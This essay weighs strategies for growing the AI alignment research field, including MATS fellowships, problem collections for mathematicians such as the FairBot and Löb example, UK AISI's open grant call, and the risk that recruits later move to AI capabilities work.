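The institute resembles Delbrück's phage course, where at least 23% of the students became recognised researchers. At the same rate, about seven of the 30 mathematicians would end up in alignment. That would add little to the whole field but a lot to its most mathematical branches. Professors may stay less often than the phage students did, because they have secure jobs to return to.

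### Training many newcomers

Supporters of recruiting many new researchers point out that a few hundred people work on alignment, while far more work on making AI more capable. Some propose persuading AI researchers one conversation at a time and having each recruit mentor others, so that the field grows exponentially. Critics reply that there are hundreds of thousands of AI researchers and engineers, that some prominent ones have considered the arguments for many hours without changing their minds, and that the field would run out of mentors long before it ran out of candidates.

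MATS, a 12-week research fellowship in AI safety, is a more practical version of this strategy. It gives fellows a mentor, housing, a stipend of $6,400 a month and money for computing. For the summer 2026 intake, 2,203 people applied and 126 received offers, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. There were about three times as many applicants as people in the whole technical field. Almost 700 applicants were interested in theory, and 36 of them received offers. Interest is therefore high, but places are limited. Each intake has about 100 mentors for about 120 fellows.

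MATS has begun running three intakes a year, which would mean about 360 fellows annually. MATS reports that 75% of those who finished before 2026 now work in AI safety or security. At that rate, the program would supply about 270 people a year, about a quarter of the 1,100 who worked on technical safety, policy or advocacy in 2025. The field would grow by less, because some fellows would have joined anyway and others would later leave.

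In a 2025 survey by MATS, 32 alumni credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CVs, 24 with giving them professional connections and 21 with providing a mentor's reference. Satisfied alumni were probably more likely to reply. Still, the answers suggest that newcomers need someone to vouch for them as well as training. A letter from an insider in their new discipline similarly helped PhD applicants.

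Programmes for newcomers can also produce the dense groups that supporters of concentration want. Alumni of MATS, one such programme, co-founded Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, and Timaeus. Timaeus later helped to form Resolution, so some of Resolution's founders came through MATS, although Resolution mostly doesn't plan to train beginners.

MATS accepts only about one applicant in 17, so it is not a pure test of size. It tries to add people without lowering the field's talent density, but this requires predicting who will be good. MATS (2026) found that applications explained between 8% and 34% of the differences in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the intake. A coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did. Mentors rated only the people MATS had accepted, which makes any selection test look less useful than it is. Even so, the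 result suggests that the field's future stars may be hard to identify before they have tried the work.

### Problems written for outsiders

Researchers new to alignment need something to work on, however senior they are. The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’*, which describes a six-week programme in late 2025, says that many mathematicians want to contribute but "lack a clear entry point". MIRI had tried to provide such an entry point a decade earlier.

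*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) is another attempt to recruit mathematicians. Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, arranges the subject by mathematical field, so a logician or geometer can turn straight to familiar material. Each part ends with a problem that requires no prior experience in AI safety.

One example uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Suppose the players are computer programs that can read each other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots seem stuck, because each must prove that the other will cooperate before it cooperates itself.

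The logician Martin Löb published a theorem in 1955 that solves this. If a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement. Here the statement is "both FairBots cooperate". If a proof of it existed, each FairBot would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can verify this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the statement, and the two programs cooperate.

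A real program can't search for proofs forever, so Levine asks how long a proof the programs must be able to search for in order to cooperate. Unlike many questions in alignment, this one has a definite answer, and a mathematician would know when they had found it.

The FairBot result dates from 2014, so the early work did leave usable material. Levine has also opened a public collection of problems and describes it as an effort to draw mathematicians into AI safety. AI systems wrote most of its initial contents, including about 200 pages in one night. A second AI system checked them and found a gap in a published proof by Andrew Critch, who then corrected it.

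This shows a weakness of problem lists. If an outsider can start on a problem without knowing the field, an AI system may soon be able to solve it. The lists may then be more useful for getting mathematicians interested than for getting answers. It is too early to know how many people Levine's list will recruit.

Top researchers may care more about whether a problem is interesting than whether it is important. In an online discussion of why capable people don't work on AI safety, one participant argued that top mathematicians mostly choose topics they find interesting, though Tsimerman is an exception. Another pointed to Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and other physicists who worked on the atomic bomb because they understood the stakes, some before any government backed the project. But those physicists already had a good theory of the atom to work from, while alignment researchers still disagree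 about what a theory should explain.

### An open call for grants

UK AISI recruited through an open call rather than by personal invitation. Its Alignment Project launched in July 2025 and accepted applications from anyone, including people "just beginning to explore" the subject, in the words of UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The project shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The £27 million available works out to about £450,000 per funded project.

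The call attracted some very senior researchers. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who both hold named chairs in economics, are applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are trying to make the results of training easier to predict. These researchers can use methods they already know, which makes changing field much easier.

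Researchers who use familiar methods are also easier to lose. An economist who has applied a familiar theory to AI for two years can apply it to auctions when the grant ends. UK AISI first promised another round for summer 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. The British research agency ARIA offers a smaller alternative, with 15 projects of up to £500,000 each under *Mathematics for Safe AI*.

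The same people often work on both recruiting a few leading researchers and bringing in many new ones. Alex Holness-Tofts led strategy and operations for the Alignment Project, then co-founded Resolution, and is also listed as a mentor on the MATS page *Alex Holness-Tofts*. A funder can pay for both strategies at once, but experienced people have to divide their time between them.

### Does excellence in one field carry over to another?

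In a passage Colbourn quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, rejects the idea of paying $5 million each to "a bunch of legible geniuses from other fields". He argues that such people became famous in subjects where anyone can quickly tell good work from bad. In alignment, he says, they would not know where the real difficulties are, and neither they nor their funders could tell whether they were making progress.

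Colbourn replies that nobody has tried, and that the danger justifies a serious test. Leading alignment researchers could choose the people they would most like to work with, instead of relying on prizes. Colbourn also thinks a week of reading might be enough preparation because the field is so young. Hill and Yin's research makes this doubtful, since papers far from their authors' earlier work had less impact, even when the authors were highly productive. But that finding is an average over millions of papers, and the plan needs only one or two exceptions.

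The comparison with cheaper recruits depends on how likely those exceptions are. For $5 million, MATS could pay the stipends and maximum computing budgets of more than 70 technical fellows, not counting housing or staff. At its usual rate, about 55 would stay in the field. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of making an essential advance during their career, together they would have about a 5% chance. A medallist would then be the better investment only if their chance of making one in a single year were above 5%. Yudkowsky would presumably put the medallist's chance far lower and Colbourn would put it higher, but neither has data.

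### Disagreement about which problems matter

Colbourn accepts that famous recruits could produce clever work that everyone feels obliged to take seriously but that does little to reduce the danger. The field has no agreed way to prevent this, because its members disagree about what is useful. Gillen thinks most safety research, including the new team's, will not help much if superintelligence comes soon, and that work to delay it is generally more important. Resolution is betting that rapid progress on theory is possible.

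A star who chooses the wrong problem could therefore do more harm than an unknown researcher would. In the life sciences, outsiders with different ideas often entered a subfield only after its leading figure died. Resolution tries to avoid this by letting several research directors choose their own topics and hires. Recruiting many new researchers does not guarantee a variety of ideas either. Resolution complains that safety research at AI companies has narrowed to a few mostly experimental approaches, and newcomers who train under mentors from those companies may learn the same ones.

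Mathematicians also disagree about whom to work with. In August 2026, about 40 mathematicians met at OpenAI to discuss the future of their subject. Tsimerman, one of the organisers, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that there was no consensus about what the community wanted. In *Mathematicians need to act*, tasmin urges colleagues not to collaborate with AI companies at all. An independent institute can recruit people who would refuse to work for OpenAI.

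A field's social life can also put researchers off. One reader replied to Colbourn that AI safety was more of a "scene" around San Francisco than a research community, and that many capable scientists would not fit in. The reader suggested writing up ideas to ordinary academic standards, which would cost far less than a fellowship for medallists.

### Recruits who speed up AI development

People who learn how advanced AI works may end up making it more powerful. Colbourn calls this a significant risk, particularly if high pay attracts recruits who don't care much about safety. A 2024 survey by MATS listed three alumni who had gone on to work on AI capabilities, including one on the team that does the initial training of Anthropic's models. Gillen had a similar worry that Resolution's tools for automating alignment research might help automate other AI research, though Gillen's best guess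 is that Resolution will avoid this.

Losing some ordinary recruits to capabilities research is less worrying because that field is much larger than safety. Suppose 1,000 people work on safety and 100,000 on making AI more capable. If 100 people join safety and ten of them later switch, safety research has grown by 9% and capabilities research by only 0.01%. But this calculation assumes everyone is equally productive, and a field recruits stars because they are more productive than others. The risk of switching is therefore a stronger objection to paying for a few brilliant outsiders than to training hundreds of newcomers. Colbourn would ask candidates for a research plan before hiring them, to check that they understood the danger and meant to work on it.

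### When AI does part of the research

If AI systems can write proofs and run experiments, a field may need fewer people for that work. Resolution expects much of its impact to come from automation, but its founders think current models still lack the judgement, learned through long experience, to choose good definitions and worthwhile experiments. In that case, one person with excellent judgement could direct many AI systems, and talent density would matter more than field size.

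But Resolution also says that automation makes new ideas and research directions more valuable, and that healthy sciences get these partly from contact between generations. This is a reason to keep training young researchers, though more for their ideas than their labour. Automation may also arrive too late, or produce mistakes that only an expert would notice. Gillen's team joined partly to try automation and does not know how much it will help.

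### How alignment differs from the fields in these studies

American mathematicians suffered from the influx of Soviet mathematicians because the number of jobs and journal pages hardly grew. Money for alignment is growing quickly, and part of Resolution's grant depends on hiring success, so a strong recruit may create places for others instead of taking one. Resolution also expects much larger donations from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public. If the money arrives, new recruits should discourage others less than the Soviet arrivals did in mathematics.

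However, Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder so far and also provided the Mathematical AI Safety Institute's first grant. An alignment researcher who disagrees with a few large companies and funders has far fewer places to apply than a biologist, who can try a hundred other departments after one rejection. Concentrating alignment researchers in one organisation therefore carries a greater risk that everyone will pursue the same mistaken idea.

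Alignment also has few tenured posts. The Fields Institute's *Centre for Mathematical AI* advertises fellowships in mathematics for AI safety, but they last only two years. Unlike a professor on leave, a young mathematician who tries alignment may have no university post to return to. Short visits therefore suit established researchers better than beginners, who need jobs that continue after their training ends.

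The most important factor may be how soon superintelligence arrives. A MATS fellow who receives the longest extension spends about 15 months in the programme. If superintelligence were three years away, that fellow would have less than two years to use the training, compared with almost 19 years if it were 20 years away. Experienced alignment researchers can start at once, so a short deadline favours Resolution's strategy over training beginners. It favours recruiting eminent outsiders much less, because they also have to learn the subject before they can influence it.
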